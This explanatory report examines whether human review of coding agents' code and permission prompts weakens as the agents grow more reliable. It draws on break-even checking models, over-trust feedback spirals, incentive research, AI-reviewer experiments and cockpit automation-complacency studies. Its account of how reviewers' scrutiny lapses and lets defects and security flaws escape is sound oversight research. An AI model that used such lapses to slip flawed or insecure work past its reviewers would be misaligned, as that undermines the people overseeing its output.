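# Whether human review of AI-written code gets worse as coding agents become more reliable

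## What is being asked, and what would count as decay

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes code and runs commands over many steps with limited human direction. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the project's tests and tries again if the tests fail. Well-known agents include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. At some companies, agents now write most of the code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

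People are still responsible for the code that agents write. They review it, and they approve or refuse some of the actions that agents propose along the way. If an agent rarely makes mistakes, its reviewers have little reason to check carefully, and they may then miss the mistakes it still makes. Whether this happens is a separate question from whether it makes software worse.

### Reviewing code and approving actions

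Most shared software projects take in new code through pull requests, which are proposed code changes that an author submits for review before anyone merges them into the project. The reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side, usually with a description and the results of automated tests, and can comment, ask for changes, approve or reject. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on the code-hosting site GitHub by August 2025. In one of them, GitHub's Copilot agent wrote a patch for a reported problem and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer left feedback, and the agent replied and made a further change.

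A permission prompt comes earlier, while the agent is still working. Before the agent runs a command that could do damage, such as one that deletes files, installs a package or contacts an outside server, the software around it can pause and show the command to the user, who allows or refuses it.

Reviewing finished code is a different job from answering an agent's permission prompts. A code reviewer can see the whole change, run it, and leave it until tomorrow. If a defect turns up after the merge, the reviewer can usually reverse the merge, though that doesn't undo what the defect has already done. A user facing a permission prompt sees one command out of a longer plan and has to predict its effect, and some commands can't be undone. The agent waits until the user answers, and another prompt may follow within a minute.

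Code review also serves purposes that permission prompts do not. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), Addy Osmani, an engineer who helps build a tool that writes code, describes a 2013 Microsoft study. Developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified were about defects. Most of the rest shared context, taught colleagues, proposed better approaches or upheld team norms. A team could therefore write far fewer review comments and still catch as many defects.

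### Four quantities

Arguments about review often conflate four quantities. The error rate, written *q*, is the share of an agent's changes or actions that contain a defect that matters. Scrutiny is the effort a reviewer puts into checking, measured for example in active minutes, lines read or tests run. Detection probability is the chance that the reviewer catches a defect that is present. It depends on scrutiny, the reviewer's skill and how well hidden the defect is. The escape rate is the share of all changes or actions that contain a defect and pass review.

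Three of the four are tied together by simple accounting:

escape rate = *q* × (1 − detection probability)

Suppose an early agent puts a defect into 10% of its changes and reviewers catch 90% of the defects. A later agent puts a defect into 1% of its changes, and reviewers, who are now more relaxed, catch 40% of them.

| | Error rate | Defects per 1,000 changes | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
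| Early agent | 10% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Later agent | 1% | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The share of defects that reviewers miss rose sixfold, from one in ten to six in ten, but fewer defects escape because the error rate fell tenfold. The escape rate rises only when the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If the error rate had fallen only to 5%, reviewers who missed six in ten defects would have let through 30 per 1,000 changes, three times as many as at the start. At an error rate of 1%, even reviewers who caught nothing would let through 10 per 1,000, the same as at the start.

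That comparison holds the number of changes fixed, but agents have made code much easier to produce. Total escapes equal the escape rate multiplied by the number of changes. In the example, a team that makes two thirds more changes than before lets through as many defects as it used to, and a team that makes eight times as many lets through 48 defects instead of 10. Eightfold growth is plausible. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. That figure counts lines, not changes, and the company warns that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

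The identity also weights every defect equally. Six escaped security holes can be worse than ten escaped display bugs, so the kind of defect that escapes matters as well as the number.

### Three claims and five explanations

People who worry about declining review often conflate three claims: that scrutiny falls as agents improve, that reviewers miss each remaining error more often, and that more errors escape in total. Each can be true without the others. A reviewer who has better tools or reads only the risky parts can spend half the time on a change and catch as many errors. Detection rates can fall while scrutiny holds steady if the remaining errors are subtler, or because people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. More errors can also escape in total because there is more code, even if reviewers work exactly as before.

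Review decays, in the strict sense, when reviewers become less likely to catch errors of the same difficulty. Less scrutiny is at most a warning sign, since a sensible reviewer would check less as errors became rarer. An increase in the total number of errors that get past review would be bad, but it could have several causes.

Falling scrutiny has several possible causes too, and they call for different remedies. One is justified trust, where the agent does make fewer errors or other checks now cover what reading used to cover. Osmani expects people in every industry to stop reading most code line by line as other solid grounds for trusting it become available. Another is over-trust, where reviewers think the error rate is lower than it is. The software consultancy Thoughtworks warned of this in *Complacency with AI-generated code* (2024), noting that it is tempting to relax after a few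 good experiences with an assistant. A third is habituation, where reviewers respond less to a prompt or task because it has been repeated, whatever they believe about the risk. A heavier workload can also reduce scrutiny without any change of attitude. As Osmani puts it, "Nobody reads eight times as much code carefully." The last is loss of skill, since developers who no longer write code may become worse at seeing what is wrong with it. Anthropic quotes one employee who had written none for about five months.

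Justified trust and over-trust can look the same to an observer, because in both cases the reviewer glances at a change and approves it. Whether the trust is justified depends on the agent's true error rate, so it matters whether that rate has fallen, and for which errors.

### Have agents become more reliable?

Functional errors, meaning code that does not do what it should, have fairly clearly become less common. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues gave 32 models the same 119 programming tasks, 100 times each. The models came from seven families, with three successive releases in each. The share of programs that failed the functional tests fell from 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, to 6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two years later. Most other families started with lower failure rates and improved less.

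Anthropic reports a similar trend in real work. Over the year to mid-2026, its staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the tasks in the most open-ended group, up from about 26% six months earlier. But Claude itself judges the sessions, and a session counts as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. Users who check less also correct less, so laxer checking could account for some of the rise, although a jump of 50 points in six months is hard to explain that way.

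Merge rates have the same flaw. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) divides each project's period of agent use into quarters and estimates the chance that a project merges an agent's pull request at 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7% in turn, with no statistically significant differences. These quarters don't correspond to generations of models. Reviewers also decide what gets merged, so a rising rate could mean better code or more lenient reviewers.

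Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, avoid that problem because their grading stays the same. But the share of benchmark tasks an agent fails is not the error rate in merged code, partly because automated tests can pass code that a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it, would reject. In a 2026 study, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the main analysis covered those that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Some did not fix the problem or broke other code; others were only badly written. The maintainers' judgments were also an imperfect standard, since they accepted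 only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score.

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI points out that tests from real pull requests can be overly strict, because developers wrote them to validate one specific change and not every correct solution.

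Another reason is that benchmark designers usually choose hard tasks. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, shows that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 of the company's FrontierCode benchmark and 45.5% on its successor. The same model scored lower because the newer tasks were larger and the grading was stricter.

The definition of failure also varies. FrontierCode grades whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote warning messages that printed correctly, but failed because it sent part of each message through a different channel from the new one, which could cause trouble if somebody later changed that channel. It is debatable whether this is "a defect that matters". Models also typically submit one attempt on a benchmark, whereas at work an agent gets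 feedback and tries again, and reviewers reject some of what is still wrong. The errors left in merged code are those that survive feedback, retries and review. Benchmarks can therefore show the trend under fixed conditions, but they cannot supply the *q* in the identity.

The trend for security flaws is different. Code can do everything its user wants and still let an attacker in, which ordinary functional tests will not show. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore also ran each program against an input built to exploit a particular weakness. In every model family, the newest models wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest did. No family eliminated code that worked but was insecure. Among the newest flagship models, such code made up between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of all programs.

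The mix of errors can shift as models improve, as it did in the Gemini figures. Functional failures dropped from 31% to 6%, while the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell only from roughly 30% to 28%. These insecure programs therefore rose from about half of the faulty programs to more than four in five. A reviewer who put the same effort into both models' code and relied on tests to flag problems would catch a smaller share of the newer model's faults.

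Progress was also uneven. The share of code from OpenAI's models that worked but was insecure fell by about 20 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, then stopped falling. Integer overflow, an arithmetic error that attackers can exploit, had almost disappeared from Gemini 2.5 Pro's code but returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Nearly every model failed on log injection, where an attacker slips forged entries into a program's records. The tasks are single functions chosen because they invite such mistakes, and the prompts did not mention security, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often flaws occur in everyday code. The companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

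Veracode, a company that sells security testing, found little improvement. In July 2026 it announced an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, "virtually unchanged" from the year before, when the rate was 55% according to its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*. This need not contradict the finding that newer models are safer, because the average over a large and changing pool of models can stay flat while the leading model in each family improves. Veracode also has a commercial interest in the more pessimistic reading. The evidence on agents is more limited than the evidence on bare models, but it suggests the same weakness. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a literature review, cites a benchmark built from real repositories in which most of the agents' functionally correct solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

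Together, the two trends make it easy for developers to trust an agent too much. Developers see functional failures constantly and notice when they become rare. Security flaws stay hidden until someone exploits or looks for them, so developers who use an agent learn much more about its functional error rate, which has fallen further, than about its rate of security flaws.

Field data on defects in merged code come closest to what the question needs. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett followed merged pull requests in popular open-source projects for 30 days, looking for later pull requests that repaired something the earlier change had broken. Of 4,505 agent pull requests, 4.5% were followed by such a fix. Over a shared period the figures were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for humans, and within the same repositories the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for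 agents. This approximates an escape rate but probably underestimates it, because it omits defects that nobody noticed or repaired within a month. The data cannot show a trend, because the pull requests date only from December 2024 to July 2025 and the study compares different agents but not successive generations of the same model. Like most field data, they also exclude defects that reviewers caught before merging.

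## How much a reviewer should check as errors become rarer

Checking takes time, so even a conscientious reviewer has to decide when to stop. To judge whether reviewers check too little, we need to know how much checking the agent's error rate and the stakes warrant. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, works out how much a worker should check an AI's draft before passing it on. Lijo had office work in mind, but the model fits a pull request equally well.

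### The break-even error rate

A change contains a defect with probability *q*, and the reviewer spends *V* minutes checking it. If there is a defect, the chance of finding it in that time is

detection probability = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer catches 63% of defects in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 98% in 20. The formula comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. It describes someone who searches steadily and has no better idea than before of where the target is.

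A defect that the reviewer finds costs *R* minutes to repair. A defect that escapes costs *c* minutes later on, often of somebody else's time. The expected total cost, in minutes, is therefore

*V* + *q* × [detection probability × *R* + (1 − detection probability) × *c*]

To find the value of *V* that makes this as small as possible, consider one more minute of checking. After *V* minutes, the chance that the change still contains an undiscovered defect is *q* × e^(−*V*/κ). If the defect is there, another minute has a chance of roughly 1/κ of exposing it, and exposing it saves *c* − *R* minutes. The extra minute pays for itself as long as the chance of an undiscovered defect is higher than

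*q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

If *q* is above the break-even error rate *q*†, the reviewer should check until the chance of an undiscovered defect has fallen to *q*†, which takes κ × ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes. If *q* is below *q*†, the best checking time is zero.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped defect wastes 600 minutes (ten hours). The break-even rate is then 5/590, about 0.85%, or one faulty change in 118. These values are invented, and other values would change the rate substantially. If an escaped defect wastes a hundred hours, the break-even rate drops to 0.08%. The risk of a security hole therefore justifies much more checking than the risk of a misaligned button, even if the agent produces both equally often.

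Permission prompts have their own break-even rate. Suppose a user needs half a minute on average to tell whether a command is harmful, and running a harmful one would lose them ten hours. Reading the prompts then saves time only if more than about one command in 1,200 is harmful. If the damage is permanent, the threshold is much lower.

### Rarer errors, missed more often

A reviewer who follows this rule always stops when the chance of an undiscovered defect reaches *q*†. The escape rate is therefore *q*†, however good or bad the agent was to begin with, until the agent becomes so reliable that checking stops. Dividing the escape rate by the error rate gives the share of defects that the reviewer misses:

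probability of missing a defect = *q*† / *q*

As *q* falls, this rises. With the values from Lijo's example, the formulas give:

| Error rate | Best checking time | Share of defects missed | Defects escaping per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 3% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 28% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 100% | 5 |

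When the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer goes from missing one defect in twelve to missing most of them. Review has decayed in the strict sense, because the defects are no harder to find (κ is the same in every row). Yet this reviewer knows the true error rate, accounts for the full consequences of an escaped defect, and spends exactly the right amount of time on review. A falling detection rate alone is therefore not evidence of automation complacency, which means monitoring less than the error rate and the stakes warrant.

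To show that people are complacent, a study must compare their behaviour with the best possible behaviour. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes this comparison for people monitoring an automated task in a flight simulator. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time. This does not fit the usual explanation that they had grown complacent. The best monitoring strategy in that model was the same however reliable the automation was, unlike in Lijo's model, so the right response to reliability depends on the task.

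The last column of the table matters most to people who use the software. A better agent saves review time but doesn't improve the quality of the merged code until the reviewer stops checking. Until then, each tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same 11.5 minutes per change, whether from 30% to 3% or from 10% to 1%. While reviewers are still checking, a team that merges eight times as many changes lets through eight times as many defects, even if its agent's error rate has fallen from 10% to 1% and its reviewers are doing everything right.

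Other changes do affect quality. Halving κ, for example with better tests or clearer explanations of a change, halves the break-even rate and so halves the escapes. Escapes can rise if an agent stops making obvious mistakes and its remaining ones are subtle. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 3% while the average time to find a defect doubles to 10 minutes. The best checking time is then 5.7 minutes, the reviewer misses 56% of the defects, and 17 per 1,000 changes escape instead of 8.5. The shift from functional failures towards security flaws that Santos de Moura and colleagues measured could have this effect, although nobody has measured κ for either kind of flaw.

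### When someone else pays for the mistakes

Lijo's reviewer counts the ten hours lost to an escaped defect as their own, but many reviewers will not. If a reviewer counts only a tenth of that time, *c* is 60 minutes and the break-even rate rises to 10%. That reviewer would approve every change from an agent with a 5% error rate without checking it, and 50 defects per 1,000 changes would escape. This is far too little checking for the organisation, even though the reviewer has judged the agent's reliability correctly.

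*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. The worker weighs the personal benefits and drawbacks of each option, without any psychological bias, but the employer usually has more to lose from a failure. Workers who are good at spotting the AI's errors become more valuable to the employer. Workers who are poor at it may rationally hand over too much and produce worse results than they did without AI, and a more capable AI can lead more of them to do this.

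Paying reviewers for accurate results does not solve the problem, because when the agent is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything is too. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon show that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer, so some organisations may sensibly prefer a less reliable AI. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises it in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If a worker earns a fixed sum for each correct result, the pay that sustains a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*q*, where *q* is the AI's error rate. Better payment schemes can slow this growth, but if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount required still rises without limit as *q*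 approaches zero.

They propose that the organisation plant errors by making the AI give a wrong answer in a small, random share of tasks, and pay a bonus to workers who correct these errors. The reward for effort then depends on how often the organisation plants errors and how much it pays, rather than on how often the AI errs by itself. This works only if workers cannot tell the planted errors from real ones.

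### How much depends on the assumptions

Lijo's model describes how much reviewers should check, and it is a guide to how much they actually check only if they weigh the effort against the stakes. Some evidence suggests that they do. In an experiment published in 2023, which Lijo cites, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people make this trade-off when deciding whether to check an AI's advice. The people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some also described lapses that they noticed only afterwards. One had stopped verifying things until the AI cited an article that did not exist. Reviewers who don't notice how little they are checking can't be choosing the best amount.

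The detection curve is another assumption. Its main feature, that a reviewer finds less in each extra minute than in the one before, seems reasonable for code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) compared three effort settings on patches that looked right but were wrong. All the AI reviewers caught more of the wrong patches with more effort, and Claude Opus 5.5 made most of its gain between low and medium. That is consistent with diminishing returns, but three settings are too few to establish the curve's shape, and people may search differently than AI reviewers do.

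Lijo also tried curves in which finding a defect becomes harder or easier as the search goes on. With these, the escape rate changed as the agent improved, and checking time no longer fell by the same amount for each tenfold improvement. The escape rate is also only approximately constant if the reviewer stops at the first defect found. In that case, 0.60% of changes escape with a defect when the error rate is 30%, 0.77% when it is 10% and 0.84% when it is 2%, so a better agent leads to slightly more escapes.

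Lijo proves that a lower believed error rate never makes it worthwhile to check for longer, whatever the shape of the detection curve. So if the reviewer's belief is correct, a fall in the true error rate never gives them a reason to catch a larger share of the defects. How gradually that share falls depends on the curve. If a complete check finds everything and a partial check finds little, the best policy is to check everything until the error rate falls to the break-even point, and then to check nothing.

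In some related models, behaviour also changes suddenly as the AI improves. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people make a full effort while the AI is unreliable and abruptly reduce it when reliability passes a threshold. In the model that Huang and colleagues use, a slight improvement in the AI can lead a worker to switch from doing a task by hand to giving it to the AI and not checking the result. So a sudden drop in review effort after an agent improves is no better evidence of a bias than a slow decline.

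Lijo's model also assumes at most one defect per change, no false alarms and no faulty repairs. It puts no limit on a reviewer's total working hours, though the optimal checking times may add up to more hours than a team has. For example, eight thousand changes at a 3% error rate would need over 840 hours of checking, compared with about 205 hours for a thousand changes at 10%. The model omits the other purposes of review, which are a reason to read code even when searching for defects is no longer worthwhile. It also assumes that detection depends only on checking time, leaving out people's tendency to overlook rare targets.

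Nobody has estimated κ or *c* for the review of agents' code. Estimating such quantities is possible in principle, but it takes a lot of data. Huang and colleagues used records of clinicians diagnosing chest X-rays to infer that one clinician had about a 9% chance of detecting an AI error. Of the 38 cases used, the AI alone got 14 completely right and the clinician with the AI got 15, so the estimate rests on a difference of one case. Huang and colleagues present it as a demonstration of the method.

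### Believing the agent is better than it is

Over-trust adds a mistaken belief to this picture. Suppose the reviewer thinks the error rate is *q*/*m*, so that *m* = 10 means believing the agent to be ten times as reliable as it is. As long as the reviewer still checks at all, three things follow in Lijo's model:

- checking time falls by κ × ln(*m*);
- the escape rate rises from *q*† to *m* × *q*†;
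- the total expected cost, including the damage from escaped defects, rises by κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

With *m* = 10 and the same example values, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per change, including time no longer spent on repairs, but loses 33.5 minutes overall. Measuring only the time spent would therefore show an improvement. A reviewer who is too suspicious, and thinks the agent is ten times *less* reliable than it is, loses only about 7 minutes per change.

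The earlier table shows that checking time and the share of defects missed can be the same whether a reviewer's trust is justified or excessive. A reviewer who believes that a 10% agent is a 1% agent checks for 0.8 minutes and misses 85% of the defects, as does a well-informed reviewer of a real 1% agent. But the over-trusting reviewer misses 85 defects per 1,000 changes, while the well-informed reviewer misses 8.5.

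In the model, if costs are fixed and defects stay equally hard to find, a well-informed reviewer's escape rate should stay level as the agent improves, and then fall. If it rises instead, the reviewer probably trusts the agent too much.

### Learning only from the errors found

Lijo takes the reviewer's belief as given, which leaves open where over-trust would come from. The following extension lets the belief depend on experience. It is an illustration and does not come from Lijo's paper or any other study. It shows that a reviewer can drift into over-trust without being careless or biased in any other way.

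Suppose the reviewer judges the agent only by the errors that turn up in review. The current estimate of the error rate is *x*, and the reviewer checks for the time that would be best if *x* were correct. That check catches a share 1 − *q*†/*x* of the defects. After enough changes to average out chance, the reviewer has found defects in a share *q* × (1 − *q*†/*x*) of them, and adopts this as the new estimate:

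new *x* = *q* × (1 − *q*†/*x*)

The new estimate is always below the true error rate, because it omits the defects that the reviewer missed. A lower estimate leads to less checking, which finds fewer defects and may lower the estimate again. The process settles down if some value of *x* reproduces itself. Setting the new estimate equal to the old one gives

*x*² − *qx* + *qq*† = 0

which has a real solution only if *q* is at least 4*q*†, about 3.4% with the example values.

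If an agent has an error rate of 10%, a reviewer who starts with the correct figure ends up with an estimate of about 9.1%, and 0.93% of changes escape with a defect, only slightly more than the 0.85% that a well-informed reviewer would let through. With a better agent, whose error rate is 3%, the reviewer again starts with the correct figure, but the estimate falls to 2.2%, 1.8%, 1.6%, 1.4%, 1.2%, 0.9% and then 0.1%. That is below the break-even rate, so the reviewer stops checking. The reviewer then finds no more errors, which seems to confirm that there are none. All the better agent's defects escape, so 3% of changes now escape with a defect, about three times as many as with the worse agent.

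Feedback from outside the review would correct the estimate. Suppose the team traces half of all escaped defects back to the change that caused them and tells the reviewer. The updating rule becomes

new *x* = *q* × (1 − *q*†/2*x*)

and the threshold for stable checking falls from 4*q*† to 2*q*†, about 1.7%. With the 3% agent, the estimate now settles at about 2.5%, and the reviewer carries on checking. The table gives the number of defects that escape per 1,000 changes once each reviewer's estimate has settled:

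| Error rate | Reviewer knows the true rate | Reviewer counts only errors found in review | Reviewer also learns of half the escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| 3% | 8.5 | 30 | 10.2 |
| 1% | 8.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If a reviewer counts only errors found in review, more errors escape with any agent whose error rate is between 0.93% and 10% than with the 10% agent. These agents err rarely enough that the reviewer becomes less vigilant, but still often enough to need review. High initial trust can cause the same problem with a less reliable agent. A reviewer who initially believes that the 10% agent errs less than 0.85% of the time never checks its code and, without outside feedback, never learns that this belief is wrong.

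Real reviewers are rarely this naive. They hear about failures from colleagues, and they can guess that they miss some defects and correct for it. But feedback is faster and more complete for some kinds of defect than for others. The team soon hears about a crash on the first day, whereas a security hole may stay hidden for years, so security reviewers are closer to the middle column of the table. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) models a setting that avoids this problem, in which people judge an AI's verdicts and an explanation after every case reveals whether the AI was right. Their estimate of its reliability improves whether or not they check, but code reviewers get no such explanation.

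A team can also break the spiral by auditing some changes thoroughly, however reliable the agent seems. Lijo calculates how many audits would justify dropping review. If an agent's error rate were exactly the break-even rate, *q*†, a run of about 3/*q*† audits would find no defects only 5% of the time. A team that sees such a run can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*†. In the example, the team needs 352 audits without a defect. If an escaped defect takes up a hundred hours instead of ten, it needs about 3,600.

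The rule is so strict that an agent whose true error rate is half the break-even rate would pass the 352 audits only about 22% of the time. The rule assumes that an audit finds every defect, which is doubtful for security flaws, and the result holds only for the kind of task audited. If a company replaces its agent with a new version every few months, the old audits may provide little evidence about the new version.

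### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers, because an experimenter can set the true error rate of the work and decide what the reviewer is told about it. The experiment used Claude models in 540 sessions. Each draft under review was a short brief with nine figures from the financial filings of three companies, and contained either no mistake or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every figure. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

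When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it responded roughly as the prices implied. At 2%, three quarters of the reviews made no lookups. At 5%, where checking everything and checking nothing cost almost the same, 54% checked everything. At 10% and above, every review did. But 96% of reviews made either no lookups or all nine, whereas the formula predicts that effort rises gradually with the error rate. This was not quite the best policy, because partial checks had some value. In a separate test that limited the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of the defects with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

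To create over-trust, Lijo gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and told it that the rate was 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, whereas it always looked something up when given the true rate. The reviewer missed nine of the twelve seeded errors, so the share of briefs that went out with a wrong figure rose from 0% to 22.5%. Using the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage per brief.

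Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it had not become worse at recognising errors. Every escape came from a review that never looked at such a line. Skipping the check was the right decision given the claimed rate of 3%, which is below the break-even rate of 4.5%. An added instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. The escape rate was still 17.5%, and in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

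How strongly a reviewer reacts to a stated error rate probably depends on the model and on how explicit the costs are. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) measured how often AI models inspected a possible problem before proceeding with a task. When the stated likelihood of a problem rose from 10% to 70%, GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose from 60% to 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 60% to 81%. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected almost every time regardless. These changes are much smaller than in Lijo's experiment, where the prompt stated the cost of a lookup and of an error, and the reviewer went from checking almost nothing to checking everything.

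Lijo's experiment supports the claim that over-trust makes review faster and worse, at least for one AI model given explicit costs. It could not test whether the escape rate stays level as errors become rarer. Nine lookups were enough to find every defect, so none escaped when the reviewer checked fully, and the drafts at the lowest error rates contained almost no defects to miss. The experiment also did not test human reviewers, who can get bored with a repeated task or overlook an error in front of them.

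## Experiments that varied how reliable the automation was

To find out whether reliability itself makes people check less, researchers have to control how reliable the automation is. Psychologists have done this since the early 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits, because pilots had to watch over automation that seldom failed long before programmers did. The researchers decide when the automation fails, so they know how many failures people missed, which they couldn't learn from records of real code reviews.

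### Watching gauges in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator in two experiments. In one experiment, participants had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, pump fuel between tanks, and supervise an automated system that monitored four gauges, all at the same time.

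*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 participants, describes this set-up. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a pointer shifted away from the middle of its gauge. Usually the automation detected the shift, switched on a red light and corrected the fault in four seconds. When it failed to detect the shift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key.

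For some participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions.

The researchers expected people to miss more failures when reliability was constant. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but as predicted, the participants with changing reliability caught significantly more failures in all eleven later blocks. They caught over 80% after the fourth block, while the detection rate under constant reliability stayed low. Their extra vigilance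 did not measurably worsen their steering or fuel management, which were as good as the other group's.

The automation's level of reliability, as opposed to its steadiness, made no significant difference. Participants caught about the same share of the malfunctions the automation missed, whether it missed two per block or seven. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people check less simply because errors are rarer. If the researchers divided the 24 participants evenly, just six worked at each constant level, too few to reveal anything but a large difference. The researchers suspected that complacency could limit performance even at reliability of 99% or above, levels they did not test.

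The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a complete breakdown, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. Those used to constant reliability did better than before but still did worse than the other group.

The feedback participants received may explain part of this. The pointer jumped back to the centre when they caught a failure, but a fault they missed corrected itself after ten seconds without notifying them. Like the reviewer in the extension of Lijo's model who counts only the errors found in review, they could easily have come to overestimate the automation. That would have been harder when the number of failures swung between two and seven. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from Langer's.

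The number of tasks also mattered. When monitoring the gauges was the participants' only job, Parasuraman and colleagues found that they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. So the pointers were easy enough to see, and participants with several tasks missed failures because their attention was elsewhere. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, also explains such misses mainly by attention, and extends the explanation to automation bias, the tendency to act on a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence.

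### More reliable systems and single failures

Automation in real cockpits does not fail several times in ten minutes, so Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman studied how well people monitor for a single failure, in experiments published in 1996. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested monitoring for a single failure in a highly reliable system. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and in one of the two studies the automation failed only once in three sessions.

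*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) gives a fuller account of what appear to be the same studies. People monitored much worse at realistic levels of reliability, and with highly reliable systems they kept getting worse as they gained experience. They also trusted more reliable automation more, and people who trusted it more monitored it less well. Performance was even worse with displays that required more thought.

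These results differ from the earlier finding that the level of reliability made no difference. A 1993 study by May and colleagues also differs from it. People in that study detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand. The earlier experiment most likely found no difference because it was small and compared two levels of reliability that were both poor. On balance, the cockpit evidence suggests that people miss a larger share of failures as automation becomes more reliable.

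It is less clear that trust causes the misses, because Bailey controlled the automation's reliability but not participants' trust in it. People who are inattentive for other reasons may also report more confidence in the system. Each participant had only one failure to find, so estimating a detection rate with any precision takes many participants.

### When a missed failure counts as complacency

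In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they argue that the term blames the operator for missing a signal when the fault may lie in the system's design. More broadly, they argue that missed failures do not prove complacency, because someone who divides their attention optimally among several tasks will still miss some events. A researcher therefore has to work out how much monitoring would have been optimal before calling an operator complacent.

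In the gauge task, a failure stayed visible for ten seconds, so a participant had to glance at the gauges at least every ten seconds, or 60 times per block, to be sure of catching every failure. At 87.5% reliability, those 60 glances would catch two failures. Glancing every 20 seconds would halve the number of glances and catch one of the two on average. Whether this is complacent or sensible depends on how much a missed failure matters compared with a moment's inattention to steering, which the experiment did not specify. Parasuraman and colleagues also told participants to focus on steering and fuel, because the gauges were automated, while still supervising the automation.

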